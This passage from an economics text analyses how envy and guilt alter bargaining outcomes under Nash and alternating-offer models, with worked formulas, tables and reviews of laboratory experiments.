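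δ₁x + (1 − δ₁)(x − y) = x − (1 − δ₁)y,

where y is party 2's money. This is the relative-payoff function with a = 1 − δ₁, and b is likewise 1 − δ₂. With δ₁ = 1 and δ₂ = 0.5, their formula gives party 2 two thirds of the money, as above. Their general conclusion is that the "more rational" party gets less.

Tang and Xu describe the comparison only as jealousy of a party that receives more, but their formula also rewards a party for being ahead. This reward moves the split away from 50/50. If the payoff counted the difference only when a party was behind, it would be a Fehr-Schmidt utility, and the predicted split would return to 50/50. The conclusion that irrationality is an advantage therefore depends on players enjoying being ahead.

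They also propose using the full payoff function to predict what people will do, but only the money part to judge how well off they are. By that standard, envy makes a party better off. The comparison is less clear if envy counts as part of well-being, because envy changes the party's utility as well as its money.

Relative-payoff envy can also make agreement impossible. A deal that benefits both parties exists only if their minimum acceptable shares add up to less than the whole:

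a/(1 + a) + b/(1 + b) < 1.

Multiplying out reduces this to ab < 1. Kirchsteiger's condition is stricter, requiring both a and b to be below 1. Suppose a = 2 and b = 0.25. Party 1 insists on at least two thirds, but party 2 will accept anything above one fifth, so they can still agree. The Nash solution gives party 1 about $73.

Agreement fails only when both parties' δs are zero, since each then needs more than half to be better off than with no deal. Tang and Xu mistakenly state that it fails if either δ falls to zero. If δ₁ = 0 and δ₂ = 1, then a = 1 and b = 0, so ab = 0 and a deal exists. Their own formula then gives party 1 $75 and party 2 $25.

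Their business example is a start-up that went into liquidation in 2024 after its founder and an investor failed to agree on a rescue. According to the founder, the investor at one point asked for 80% of the company for one yuan, and everyone lost when it closed. The story shows that people sometimes fail to make a valuable deal. It isn't good evidence for the model, because it is only the founder's account and a self-interested founder might also have given up on an investor whose terms kept getting worse.

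Under Fehr-Schmidt utility, two people always have a deal they would both accept, because each person's minimum acceptable share is below one half. Explaining why they fail to agree requires a further assumption, such as uncertainty about how envious the other side is.

### Smooth penalties

The 50/50 result does not depend on the kink in the Fehr-Schmidt function. In *Wage Bargaining when Workers Have Fairness Concerns*, Gogova and Kragl (2016) study a firm that cares only about profit and a worker who compares their net pay with that profit. The worker's penalty for inequality is smooth and grows faster as the gap widens, and being behind hurts more than being ahead by the same amount. Both sides get zero if they fail to agree. With equal bargaining power, they split the gain equally, however much the worker dislikes inequality.

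The worker's preferences do change the contract, however. A self-interested worker would accept a fixed wage, which leaves the firm with more than the worker when output is high and less when it is low. The inequity-averse worker dislikes both gaps, so the contract includes a bonus equal to half the difference between high and low output, which gives the firm and the worker equal amounts in both cases.

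Birkeland and Tungodden, in *Fairness motivation in bargaining*, prove a similar result when both parties have the quadratic utility x − k(x − s)², where s is the share a party thinks is fair and k is how much it cares about fairness. If both think an equal split is fair, the Nash solution is 50/50 for any two values of k, even when one party doesn't care about fairness at all. The result fails when the parties have other ideas of a fair share.

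In both models, the penalty and its slope are zero at the equal split. An envious party's gain at that split is $50, and an extra dollar adds a dollar to it, as for a self-interested party. The percentage changes in gains that determine the Nash solution are therefore the same as without envy.

Both results also depend on an assumption about what happens if the talks fail. Birkeland and Tungodden set each party's utility to zero in that case, as though the bargaining had never taken place, and acknowledge that this is debatable. Suppose instead that party 1 still feels entitled to $50 after a breakdown, that its k is 0.04, and that party 2 is self-interested. Getting nothing now gives party 1 a utility of −100. Its gain from an equal split is 150 rather than 50, so an extra dollar adds only 0.7% to its gain but reduces party 2's gain by 2%. The Nash solution falls to about $37 for party 1.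 Party 1's concern for fairness weakens its position because it has more to lose if there is no deal. Envy in the strict sense doesn't have this effect, because it disappears after a breakdown.

Birkeland and Tungodden also describe an experiment that includes bargains between equally placed people. Participants typed text for ten minutes at a randomly assigned rate per word, then took turns making offers on how to divide their combined earnings, which shrank by 4% with each refusal. In 15 of the bargains, both people had typed the same amount at the same rate, and all 15 ended in an equal split. Fehr-Schmidt utility and quadratic utility both predict this, as does the assumption that people care only about their own money. If people had relative-payoff preferences, differed in how envious they were and knew this about each other, at least some of the 15 should have ended unequally. But the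 participants were anonymous, and a very envious person had no obvious way to show it except by refusing offers, so the results are only weak evidence against the relative-payoff function.

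## The Nash split when one side is better placed

Fehr-Schmidt envy doesn't change the Nash split between equally placed parties because neither is behind at 50/50. But suppose they are dividing $100, and if the talks fail, party 1 gets $40 and party 2 gets nothing. Two self-interested parties would settle on 70/30, which leaves party 2 $40 behind. An envious party 2 will hold out for more, so the split moves towards equality. How far it moves depends on how envious party 2 is and on whether it would still mind party 1's $40 if the talks failed.

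### The general formula

Let T be the total, d₁ and d₂ the two parties' fallbacks, with d₁ the larger, and S = T − d₁ − d₂ the surplus. Party 1 gets x and party 2 gets T − x. For now, we ignore guilt and assume that party 1 gets the larger share.

Party 1 is then ahead with or without a deal, so it feels no envy. Its gain from a deal is x − d₁, whatever its own α.

Party 2 is behind either way. With a deal, its utility is

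(1 + 2α)(T − x) − αT.

Without one, it has d₂ while party 1 has d₁, so its utility is

d₂ − α(d₁ − d₂).

Party 2's minimum acceptable share, m₂, is the value of T − x that makes these two utilities equal:

m₂ = [d₂ + α(T − d₁ + d₂)]/(1 + 2α) = d₂ + S·α/(1 + 2α).

The second step uses T − d₁ + d₂ = S + 2d₂. Party 2 therefore insists on its fallback plus a fraction of the surplus. That fraction is a quarter at α = 0.5 and a third at α = 1, the same as the fraction of the whole sum that an equally placed responder demands.

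Party 2's gain from a deal is (1 + 2α)(T − x − m₂). The constant factor drops out of the Nash product, which leaves the product for two self-interested parties with fallbacks of d₁ and m₂. Party 1's share is therefore

x = d₁ + w(T − d₁ − m₂).

The amount in brackets equals S(1 + α)/(1 + 2α). Without envy it would be S, so envy multiplies party 1's gain by (1 + α)/(1 + 2α). This fraction falls from 1 towards one half as α rises from 0, so envy never reduces party 1's gain by more than half.

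The formula is valid only if party 1 ends up ahead, but it can give party 1 less than half of the total even when party 1 would get at least half without envy. In that case the solution is an equal split, because the Nash product rises until party 1 reaches half, while party 2 is ahead and has nothing to envy in the deal, and then falls once party 2 starts to envy party 1. Party 1 therefore gets the larger of the formula's amount and half of the total. If party 1's fallback is more than half of the total, it would refuse an equal split, and the formula applies as it stands.

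In the $100 example with fallbacks of $40 and zero, the surplus is $60. At α = 0.5, party 2 insists on at least $15, which leaves $45 of the surplus. With equal power, party 1 gets half of that on top of its fallback and party 2 gets half on top of its minimum, so the split is 62.5/37.5. Moving one more dollar to party 2 would raise its utility by 2 units, or 4.4% of its gain of 45, and reduce party 1's gain of $22.50 by the same percentage, so the product of the two gains is at its maximum. At α = 1 the split is 60/40. Party 1 never gets less than $55, however envious party 2 is.

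These predictions assume that party 1 knows how envious party 2 is. Schwaninger (2021), in *Sharing with the Powerless Third*, which also applies inequity aversion to the Nash solution, acknowledges this assumption and argues that bargainers reveal their preferences through repeated offers. But a party can use its offers to bluff. If the parties are equally placed and have Fehr-Schmidt utility, neither gains by pretending to be envious. Here, where one party is better placed, a self-interested party 2 that convinces party 1 its α is 1 gets $40 instead of $30.

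### Does envy outlast the talks?

The derivation assumes that party 2 still minds being behind after the talks have failed. If party 2 gets nothing while party 1 collects $40, party 2's utility at α = 0.5 is −20. A deal therefore brings it money and also reduces its envy, which makes it keener to agree.

Suppose instead that envy ends with the talks. Party 2's utility without a deal is then just d₂, and its minimum acceptable share becomes

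m₂ = (d₂ + αT)/(1 + 2α).

At α = 0.5 this is $25 instead of $15, and the split is 57.5/42.5. The rest of the formula, including the floor at half, is unchanged. The table gives both predictions for equal power and fallbacks of $40 and zero.

| Envy (α) | Party 2's minimum, lasting envy | Split | Party 2's minimum, envy ends with the talks | Split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 70/30 | 0 | 70/30 |
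| 0.25 | 10 | 65/35 | 16.7 | 61.7/38.3 |
| 0.5 | 15 | 62.5/37.5 | 25 | 57.5/42.5 |
| 1 | 20 | 60/40 | 33.3 | 53.3/46.7 |
| 2 | 24 | 58/42 | 40 | 50/50 |
| 4 | 26.7 | 56.7/43.3 | 44.4 | 50/50 |

If envy ends with the talks, the split reaches 50/50 at α = 2 and stays there for higher α, but if envy lasts, the split never reaches 50/50 with these fallbacks. At α = 1, the two assumptions give predictions almost $7 apart, which is a larger difference than doubling α from 1 to 2 makes under either assumption.

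Lasting envy is the natural assumption for most laboratory experiments, where the experimenter announces both fallbacks and pays them out. In Fehr and Schmidt's model, people compare the payoffs at stake in the experiment, which include the fallbacks. The assumption also suits parties who stay in contact, such as a firm and its workers during a strike. But if the buyer and seller of a used car fail to agree and never meet again, envy probably ends with the talks. Birkeland and Tungodden had this kind of case in mind when they set the utility of a breakdown to zero.

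There is some direct evidence that people can feel envy after negotiations break down. *Prospect Theory, Fairness, and the Escalation of Conflict at Negotiation Impasse* (Miettinen, Ropponen and Sääskilahti, 2019) reports an experiment in which 316 students negotiated in pairs over 200 units of money. If a pair failed to agree, one party kept all 200 units and the other got 10. The worse-off party could accept this or start a fight, which left it with 8 units and the other party with 86 in one version and 182 in another. A self-interested person would not fight, but 48% of the worse-off parties did in each version.

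With Fehr-Schmidt utility, someone who is behind would fight in the first version if α were above about 0.02 and in the second if it were above 0.125, so the choices are consistent with quite mild envy. But the sacrifice was tiny, because two units were worth 14 euro cents. Some of the fights may also have been mistakes, since 17% of the worse-off parties did not fight in a third version where fighting would have earned them more. The better-off party was also keeping the sum they had been negotiating over, which makes the comparison hard to avoid. The experiment doesn't show that people would feel the same about $40 the other party gets from somebody else.

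The experiment shows that envy can affect the fallbacks themselves. If party 2 can only feel envy after a breakdown, lasting envy weakens its position. If it can act on that envy by destroying some of party 1's money, a breakdown also becomes less attractive to party 1. When the worse-off party accepted a breakdown without fighting, the pair had 210 units in total, compared with 200 if they agreed. In the version where fighting left them with 8 and 86, a fight would have destroyed more than half of the 210, so they had a good reason to settle. Miettinen and colleagues found that pairs settled most often when fighting was expensive.

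If party 2 ignores party 1's $40 after a breakdown, it might also ignore it when judging a deal. It would then compare what each party gains by agreeing, not their total receipts. At 70/30 each gains $30, so there is nothing to envy and the split stays at 70/30 for any α. The bargaining problem then has the same form as one in which equally placed parties divide $60. Using the formula therefore requires deciding what the parties compare as well as when they compare it.

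### Party 1's share as its fallback grows

The table shows party 1's share of the $100 for different values of its own fallback, with party 2's fallback held at zero, α at 0.5 and equal bargaining power.

| Party 1's fallback | No envy | Lasting envy | Envy ends with the talks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 10 | 55 | 50 | 50 |
| 20 | 60 | 50 | 50 |
| 30 | 65 | 56.25 | 52.5 |
| 40 | 70 | 62.5 | 57.5 |
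| 60 | 80 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 80 | 90 | 87.5 | no deal |

Without envy, party 1's share rises by 50 cents for each dollar added to its fallback. With lasting envy, its share stays at $50 until its fallback reaches $20, then rises by 62.5 cents per dollar. In general, this rise begins when the fallback reaches α/(1 + 3α) of the total, which is 25% for α = 1 and never more than a third.

The slope is steeper because an extra dollar in party 1's fallback also increases the envy that party 2 would feel after a breakdown, which lowers party 2's minimum acceptable share by 25 cents. Party 1 gets half of the combined $1.25, or 62.5 cents. An extra dollar in party 2's fallback raises party 2's share by only 37.5 cents, compared with 50 cents without envy.

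If envy ends with the talks, the flat stretch is a little longer, up to $25, and the line then rises by the usual 50 cents per dollar. Party 2's minimum stays at $25 however good party 1's fallback is, so no deal is acceptable to both once that fallback exceeds $75. With a fallback of $80, the two parties would forgo a surplus of $20. Party 2 would rather have nothing after a breakdown than $10 in a deal that gives party 1 $90. This can't happen with lasting envy, because party 2's minimum is then less than half of the surplus.

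Experiments have found that shares respond less to fallbacks than the standard theory predicts. *How sensitive are bargaining outcomes to changes in disagreement payoffs?* (Anbarci and Feltovich, 2013) reports that participants responded only about half as much as predicted to changes in their own fallback and in their opponent's. In the envy model, the flat stretch would lower the average response but the steeper part would raise it, so testing the model requires measuring the response at different fallback levels.

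### Envy on both sides

Because party 1 is ahead with or without a deal, its Fehr-Schmidt envy does not affect the split. Two people with identical preferences (α = 1) therefore reach 60/40 in the running example instead of 70/30.

Relative-payoff utility gives a different answer, because party 1 also enjoys its lead. Suppose each party's utility is its own money minus a times the other's, with the same a for both, and this also applies after a breakdown. Each party's minimum acceptable share is then its fallback plus the same amount:

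dᵢ + S·a/(1 + a).

With a = 0.5, party 1 insists on at least $60 and party 2 on at least $20. Party 2's dislike of being behind raises its minimum by $20, and party 1's pleasure in being ahead raises its minimum by the same amount. They split the remaining $20 equally, which gives 70/30 again. Any other value of a below 1 would give the same split.

If only party 2 had this preference, the split would be 60/40, the same as under Fehr-Schmidt utility with α = 1. The two functions again represent the same preferences for a poorer party, so the predictions differ only because of how the richer party feels about its lead. Only relative-payoff envy could move the split between equally placed parties, but here Fehr-Schmidt envy moves it and relative-payoff envy of equal strength does not.

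The 70/30 split also assumes that party 2 would still mind party 1's $40 if the talks broke down. If the parties compare payoffs only within a deal, party 2's minimum rises to $33.33 at a = 0.5, party 1's stays at $60, and the split becomes 63.3/36.7.

### Unequal bargaining power

A party can also be better placed because it is the stronger bargainer. Suppose both fallbacks are zero and w is above one half. Neither party is behind after a breakdown, so it doesn't matter whether envy outlasts the talks. Party 1's share of the total is

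w(1 + α)/(1 + 2α),

or one half if that is larger. At α = 0.5 this is three quarters of w, so any w between 1/2 and 2/3 gives an equal split. At 50/50, an extra dollar would raise party 1's gain by 2% and lower party 2's by 4%, so party 1 needs twice as much power as party 2 before the product starts to rise. The upper limit for w is 0.6 at α = 0.25, 0.75 at α = 1 and 0.9 at α = 4. If party 1 has the same envy as party 2, the range extends equally far in the other direction, so at α = 0.5 any w from 1/3 to 2/3 gives 50/50.

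An equal split is therefore weak evidence of equal power. If w reflects patience, party 1 could discount the future at half party 2's rate and still get only half the money. Birkeland and Tungodden report that agreements in alternating-offers experiments tend to cluster around an equal split even when participants have unequal power. Envy could explain this, but so could a belief that equal shares are fair.

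When w is above the range and α = 0.5, each additional percentage point of power raises party 1's share by 75 cents, compared with a dollar without envy. At w = 0.8 the split is 60/40. At w = 1, party 1 has all the power, as in the ultimatum game, and party 2 gets its minimum acceptable share of $25.

When nobody is envious, a $40 fallback with equal power produces the same 70/30 split as a w of 0.7 with fallbacks of zero. At α = 0.5, the fallback gives party 1 $62.50 if envy is lasting, or $57.50 if it ends with the talks, but the extra power gives it only $52.50. Unlike bargaining power, a fallback still pays party 1 when the talks fail.

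### Guilt

So far party 1 has not minded being ahead. If it has guilt β below one half, each dollar that moves from party 2 to party 1 is worth only 1 − 2β to party 1, because the dollar also widens its lead by two dollars. If it feels guilt after a breakdown too, it will accept any share above

d₁ − S·β/(1 − 2β).

This is party 1's effective fallback, which replaces d₁ in the formula. The floor at half still applies. When β is above one half, party 1 would itself choose an equal split if that gave it at least its fallback.

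Guilt changes the split more than the same amount of envy does. In the running example with no envy, β = 0.1 lowers party 1's effective fallback from $40 to $32.50 and its share from $70 to $66.25. At β = 0.2 the effective fallback is $20 and the split is 60/40, which envy alone produces only at α = 1. At β = 0.25 the split is 55/45, which envy alone approaches but never reaches. When β = 0.25 and α = 0.5, the formula gives party 1 less than $50, so the floor applies and the split is 50/50.

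The difference arises because envy multiplies the value of party 2's dollars by 1 + 2α, while guilt multiplies the value of party 1's by 1 − 2β. An α of 0.5 doubles the value of a dollar to party 2, and a β of only 0.25 halves its value to party 1. A little guilt in the richer party can therefore matter as much as strong envy in the poorer one, and a prediction that leaves guilt out may overstate how much the richer party gets.

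The effect of guilt also depends on whether party 1 would still feel it if the talks failed. If it would not, a β of 0.25 lowers its effective fallback only to $30, and the split without envy is 65/35 instead of 55/45. Party 1 keeps more because a breakdown, which would leave it with $40 and no guilt, is less unpleasant.

Guilt also widens the range of bargaining power that leads to an equal split. When both fallbacks are zero, α = 0.5 and β = 0.25, party 1 gets half for any w from 1/2 to 0.8.

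### Wages and lost welfare

Gogova and Kragl model bargaining between a firm and an inequity-averse worker, who split the gain equally when they have equal power. When one side is stronger, it earns more, but the split is closer to equal than it would be with a self-interested worker.

The contract can specify the worker's effort directly, so effort and the total amount of money to share are the same in every case. But the worker's dislike of inequality reduces what Gogova and Kragl call total welfare, the sum of the firm's profit and the worker's utility. The loss equals the worker's penalty for inequality, which is zero when bargaining power is equal. If the firm has all the power and can make a final offer, it has to pay the worker extra to accept the unequal split. A worker who cares more about inequality then earns more money but is no better off, because the extra pay only makes up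 for the stronger dislike.

In the linear model's $100 example, with zero fallbacks and α = 0.5, there is no welfare loss as long as party 1's power w is between 1/2 and 2/3. At w = 0.8 the split is 60/40, party 2's penalty is 10, and total welfare is 90. At w = 1 total welfare falls to 75. In Gogova and Kragl, where the penalty is smooth, any difference in power causes some loss. Giving more power to the weaker side would therefore raise total welfare, so they suggest that regulators may have an interest in balancing the power of firms and workers.

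This welfare loss involves no wasted money, unlike a strike or a refused offer, and the two sides could not recover it by making a different deal that suited both. Moving from 75/25 to 50/50 would raise party 2's utility by 50 and cost party 1 $25, but party 2 could not compensate party 1 without bringing back the gap. The loss exists only if one adds the two parties' utilities together, and that sum, unlike Nash's solution, depends on the units used to measure each utility. Gogova and Kragl acknowledge that other measures of welfare are possible.

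When the two sides' power is unequal, their model also predicts a contract that keeps the gap between the firm's profit and the worker's net pay the same whether output is high or low. This follows from the assumption that the penalty grows faster as the gap widens, which makes one large gap worse than two moderate ones. Miettinen and colleagues found evidence against this assumption. When a lottery decided the result of a fight, with the same average payoffs as before, the share of worse-off parties who fought rose from 48% to 73% in one version and to 64% in the other. A linear penalty predicts no change, and one that grows faster as the gap widens predicts fewer fights. The increase suggests that an extra dollar of inequality hurts less when the gap is already large. If workers feel the same way, a firm would do better to concentrate the gap in either good or bad times.

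Gogova and Kragl prove that a weaker worker's wage rises with the worker's concern for equality, and that a slightly stronger worker's wage falls. Their numerical solutions suggest that the wage falls for all stronger workers. A weaker worker therefore gains by exaggerating this concern and a stronger one by hiding it, while a firm has reason to find out which kind of worker it is hiring.

Gogova and Kragl set both fallbacks to zero and say that their main results still hold if each fallback is less than half of the gain. But when the fallbacks differ, equal bargaining power no longer guarantees equal pay. Suppose the firm can fall back on $40 out of $100 and the worker on nothing, and the worker's dislike of inequality ends with the talks. With the paper's smooth penalty, equal power leaves the firm ahead. The split is 50/50, which avoids the welfare loss, only if the firm's bargaining power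 is one sixth and the worker's is five sixths.

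## The split when offers are made in turn

When the parties follow an explicit procedure, their bargaining power depends on the order of proposals and on what each side would lose by a refusal. With several rounds, envy also changes which offers a party would refuse later, so it can raise the share of a party that never receives less than the other.

### A single offer

In the ultimatum game, a proposer who knows the responder's envy and doesn't mind being ahead offers the smallest share the responder will accept, α/(1 + 2α). This is also the weighted Nash solution at w = 1.

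The proposer's own envy has no effect, because the proposer never has to respond to an offer. Its guilt has no effect either when β is below one half, because it still prefers to keep each extra dollar. When β is above one half, the proposer offers an equal split.

### Alternating offers without a deadline

Suppose the parties make alternating offers with no last round. Both have the same discount factor δ and envy α, and neither feels guilt. Let x be the proposer's share, and assume it is more than half.

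If party 2 refuses, it proposes next and gets x. It is then ahead and feels no envy, so refusing is worth δx today. If it accepts, it gets 1 − x and is 2x − 1 behind, which is worth (1 − x) − α(2x − 1). Party 1 offers just enough to make the two equal, which gives

x = (1 + α)/(1 + 2α + δ).

Kohler derives this formula and proves that no other outcome is subgame perfect. The parties agree in the first round, as they do without envy. It makes no difference whether δ stands for impatience or for money that disappears, because halving both payoffs halves the Fehr-Schmidt utility. (This is true only if both parties have the same δ.)

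The table shows the first mover's share in per cent.

| Envy (α) | δ = 0 | δ = 0.5 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 66.7 | 52.6 |
| 0.25 | 83.3 | 62.5 | 52.1 |
| 0.5 | 75 | 60 | 51.7 |
| 1 | 66.7 | 57.1 | 51.3 |

At δ = 0, a refusal leaves both parties with nothing, so the game is an ultimatum game. At δ = 0.9, self-interested parties split the money almost equally, so envy changes the split little. As δ approaches 1, the split approaches 50/50, which matches the Nash solution for equally placed parties.

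Envy matters more when one party is more patient. With discount factors of 0.95 for party 1 and 0.9 for party 2, party 1 gets about $69 without envy. If both have α = 0.5, Kohler's formula for unequal parties gives it about $52.50. The Nash solution again gives a similar split, because this difference in patience corresponds to a w of about two thirds, where party 1 just starts to get more than half.

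Party 2 gains money from envy but isn't better off. At δ = 0.5 and α = 0.5 it gets $40 instead of $33.33, but it minds being $20 behind, so its utility is only 30. Party 1's utility falls too, from 66.7 to 60.

### Why the first mover's envy helps it

Party 1's envy can increase its share even though it is ahead in the agreed split. In the ultimatum game, by contrast, its envy is irrelevant. At δ = 0.5, party 1 gets 71.4% if it has α = 0.5 and party 2 is self-interested, compared with 66.7% if both are self-interested.

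The reason is what would happen in the second round, which the parties never reach. If party 2 refused the opening offer, $50 would be left and party 2 would propose. A self-interested party 1 would accept $16.67, because by waiting it could get no more than two thirds of the remaining $25. An envious party 1 would refuse $16.67, which would leave it $16.67 behind and be worth only 8.3 to it, and would hold out for $21.43. Party 2 would then keep $28.57 rather than $33.33, so it accepts $28.57 at the start.

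Party 1's threat to refuse $16.67 is credible only because of envy, and party 2 concedes before party 1 has to carry it out.

The responder's envy affects the split more than the first mover's, because it applies to the whole $100, while the first mover's applies to the $50 left after a refusal. If only party 2 has α = 0.5, party 1's share falls to 57.1%. If both do, it is 60%. Kohler points out that a first mover who is much more envious than the other party can get more than it would if neither were envious. At δ = 0.5, this is possible only if party 2's α is below 0.25. If party 2's α is 0.1, party 1 needs an α above one third.

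### Guilt can make the split less equal

Kohler and Schlag (2017), in *Inequality aversion causes equal or unequal division in alternating-offer bargaining*, add guilt to this game. When both parties have the same α and β, and β is below one half, the first mover gets

x = (1 + α − βδ)/(1 + 2α + δ(1 − 2β)).

With δ = 0.5 and no envy, a β of 0.25 raises the first mover's share from 66.7% to 70%. Guilt makes the split less equal even though it makes people dislike being ahead. If party 2 refuses an offer, it will be ahead in the next round, and guilt makes that position less valuable to it. Party 1 can therefore offer party 2 less. Party 1 feels guilty too, but as long as β is below one half, it still prefers to keep each extra dollar.

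The difference between this share and the 1/(1 + δ) that a self-interested first mover gets has the same sign as (1 − δ)(βδ − α). The split is therefore less equal than under self-interest when α is below δβ, and more equal when α is above it. If α equals δβ, the effects of envy and guilt cancel. Fehr and Schmidt's assumption that β is no larger than α rules out the less equal case. Kohler and Schlag note that one might relax the assumption for people who also care about the total that everyone receives.

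Even when envy is stronger than guilt, guilt offsets some of its effect. At α = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, giving only party 2 a β of 0.25 raises party 1's share from 60% to 61.3%, while giving only party 1 the same β lowers it to 59.7%. The leading party's guilt hardly matters here, whereas in the Nash solution with a $40 fallback and no envy, a β of 0.25 moved the split from 70/30 to 55/45. A first mover takes as much as the other side will accept, and its own guilt affects that amount only through what it would accept in a later round.

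If β is above one half, each party prefers an equal split to being ahead, so they agree on 50/50 at once, whatever their envy. With α = 0.5 and δ = 0.5, the first mover's share drops from close to 62.5% to exactly 50% as β goes from just under one half to just over. Kohler and Schlag show that several outcomes are possible when β is exactly one half.

### Experiments with two rounds

The first experiments on alternating offers stopped after two rounds, so a self-interested party 1 should open by offering party 2 whatever would be left to divide in round two.

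The table compares the average demands that responders accepted in the two versions of Güth and Tietz's game with three predictions of party 1's share. Both envy models use a minimum acceptable share of 25%, and neither includes guilt.

| Fraction left after a refusal | Self-interest | Relative-payoff (a = 1/3) | Fehr-Schmidt (α = 0.5) | Accepted demands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% | 70% | 71% | 69% |
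| 0.9 | 10% | 30% | 33% | 48% |

Both envy models come close in the first case but explain only about half of the deviation in the second. The Fehr-Schmidt model needs an α of about 2.7 to reach 48%, compared with about 0.6 for the first case. Kirchsteiger introduced fading envy to account for this first-mover advantage. Fehr-Schmidt utility produces some first-mover advantage without fading envy, because party 2 gets no pleasure from the lead it would have after refusing and so has a little less reason to refuse, but the effect is much too small.

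Responders turned down 62% of opening offers when nine tenths of the money remained after a refusal, but that is weak evidence of envy. The average demand was 57%, which left party 2 with 43%, and a self-interested party 2 could hope for up to 90% by refusing. When only a tenth remained, responders refused 19% of offers. The average demand was 71%, so party 2 was typically giving up about $29 out of $100 for a chance at $10 or less, which self-interest can't explain.

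Güth and Tietz also used an unusual rule. If party 2 refused an offer and then asked for less than it had turned down, the game ended and both got nothing. Even so, 35% of counter-offers were for less than the refused offer.

Ochs and Roth (1989), in *An Experimental Study of Sequential Bargaining*, allowed such counter-offers. Participants divided chips that were worth less money in round two, and the size of the drop could differ between the two parties. Responders refused about 15% of opening offers and 45% of the offers made in the last round. Most counter-offers asked for less money than the responder had just refused, and Ochs and Roth found a similar pattern when they reexamined data from earlier experiments.

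Fehr-Schmidt envy can explain these counter-offers, as relative-payoff envy does. Suppose $60 of the $100 is left in round two and both parties have α = 1. Party 2 can then keep $40 and leave party 1 with $20. In round one, party 2 refuses anything below $46.67, because being behind makes $46 worth less to it than the $40 it can get in round two. If party 1 offers $45, party 2 refuses and then asks for $40. With relative-payoff utility and the matching a = 1/2, party 2 refuses anything below $53.33. It would turn down an equal split of $100 to get $40 against party 1's $20, which only someone who enjoys being ahead would do.

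Kirchsteiger's model also explains a result that the standard theory does not. In that theory, party 1's own discount factor has no effect on the split in a two-round game, because party 1 never proposes again. Ochs and Roth, however, found that party 1 demanded less when its factor was higher. In Kirchsteiger's model, party 2 has to leave an envious party 1 enough money in round two to make up for its envy, and this takes fewer chips if each chip is worth more to party 1. Refusing the first offer then becomes more attractive to party 2, so party 1 has to offer more. If party 2's factor is 0.6 and both have a = 1/2, raising party 1's factor from 0.4 to 0.6 lowers party 1's predicted share from 49.5% to 46.7%. If both parties were self-interested, the predicted share would be 40% in both cases.

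Some experiments did support the assumption of self-interest. In Ochs and Roth's sessions where party 2's factor was 0.4, the standard theory predicted demands quite well. Results were also closer to the theory in experiments by Binmore and colleagues and by Neelin and colleagues, in which a quarter of the sum remained after a refusal. Kirchsteiger attributes this partly to the first mover's advantage, which partly offsets the pull towards equality when party 1 has the stronger position. He also objects to how the experimenters ran these sessions. Binmore's instructions told participants that they would do the experimenters a favour by maximising their winnings. Neelin's participants were students who had to take part and knew that their class would discuss the theory.

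Another explanation for these results is that participants didn't understand the game and fell back on an equal split. Binmore and his colleagues thought people would stop relying on such rules of thumb as they gained experience. Kirchsteiger doubts that confusion explains much. Güth and Tietz's participants were economics students who knew some game theory, and their offers moved further from the self-interested prediction when they repeated the game with a tenth remaining.

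### Experiments without a fixed last round

To approximate bargaining with no fixed end, Weg, Rapoport and Felsenthal (1990), in *Two-person bargaining behavior in fixed discounting factors games with infinite horizon*, had pairs divide 60 Israeli shekels with an undisclosed limit of 20 rounds. The limit stopped only 7 of 324 games. Zwick and Mak give the design and the predictions in *Gaming with Fairness*. The table adds the first mover's share that the Fehr-Schmidt model predicts if both parties have α = 0.5.

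| First mover's position | Discount factors (first, second mover) | Self-interest | α = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.90, 0.50 | 91% | 68% |
| Equal | 0.67, 0.67 | 60% | 56% |
| Weak | 0.50, 0.90 | 18% | 39% |

The average final offer to the first mover was highest in the weak position and lowest in the strong one, the opposite of the predicted order. Envy can't explain this. Stronger envy brings the three predictions closer together but doesn't change their order, because in Kohler's model a party's share always rises with its own patience.

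Zwick and Mak report that a model of equal money payoffs fitted well, which may explain the order. In the opening round, equal money means equal shares. After a refusal, each party's share of the pie loses value at its own rate. In the strong position, party 1's share is then worth 90% of its face value and party 2's only 50%, so equal money gives party 1 only 36% of the pie. In the weak position, party 1 gets 64%. Pairs accepted the opening demand in only 49% to 75% of games, so later rounds strongly affected the average.

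Zwick, Rapoport and Howard (1992) replaced the shrinking pie with a chance that the game would end after each refusal. Their results were closer to an equal split than to the self-interested prediction, but matched neither. People agreed in the first round more often when a refusal was more likely to end the game.

In *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, a later experiment with unequal discount factors, Binmore and colleagues found that learning, rationality and fairness all affected the outcome. Participants used the advantage of moving first, and final agreements lay between the self-interested prediction and an equal split. To fit the size of the deviations, the researchers had to allow for a bias towards refusing inequitable offers, which is roughly what envy adds to the model.

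The results look quite different when each refusal costs a fixed sum. In an experiment by Amnon Rapoport and colleagues, pairs divided 30 shekels, and each refusal cost one party 0.1 shekels and the other 2.5. If both parties care only about their own money, the one with the lower cost should get the whole pie when it moves first and nearly all of it when it moves second. Once players had gained experience, that is roughly what happened. Zwick and Mak find it puzzling that fairness matters so much when the pie shrinks and so little when refusals cost a fixed sum.

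Envy resolves part of the puzzle. When the pie shrinks after each refusal, refusing reduces the other party's money as well as one's own. When each refusal has a fixed cost instead, a party that loses $2.00 by refusing while the other loses $0.10 falls another $1.90 behind. It can't gain much in the next round either, because waiting costs the other party so little. An envious person therefore has even less reason to refuse than a selfish one, and the prediction is still that the low-cost party takes everything.

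Eythan Weg and Zwick tested a version in 1994 that bears on this explanation. Pairs divided $20 with costs of $2.00 and $0.10, and in some games either party could quit, which left both with nothing except the costs they had already paid. Self-interested people would never quit, so the option shouldn't matter. But by the third repetition, the upper quartile of first demands by low-cost parties was $18 without the option and $14 with it. The low-cost party got at least 80% of the $20 in 59% of the games it opened without the option, and in none of those it opened with it. Players quit in only 4 of 108 games.

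An envious person can credibly threaten to quit, because quitting closes the gap by leaving both sides with nothing. A responder with α = 0.75 would quit if offered less than $6, so the other party could demand at most $14. Zwick and Mak prefer a broader explanation, that the same person acts selfishly or fairly depending on the context, the source of the advantage and how much being fair costs. Their explanation can cover more cases, but the envy model predicts in advance that letting players end the game with nothing will reduce demands.

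### When envy is hidden

In every model so far, each party knows how envious the other is, so neither has a reason to make an offer that the other will refuse. Yet refusals are common in all these experiments. Kirchsteiger's explanation is that proposers don't know the other party's envy and sometimes underestimate it.

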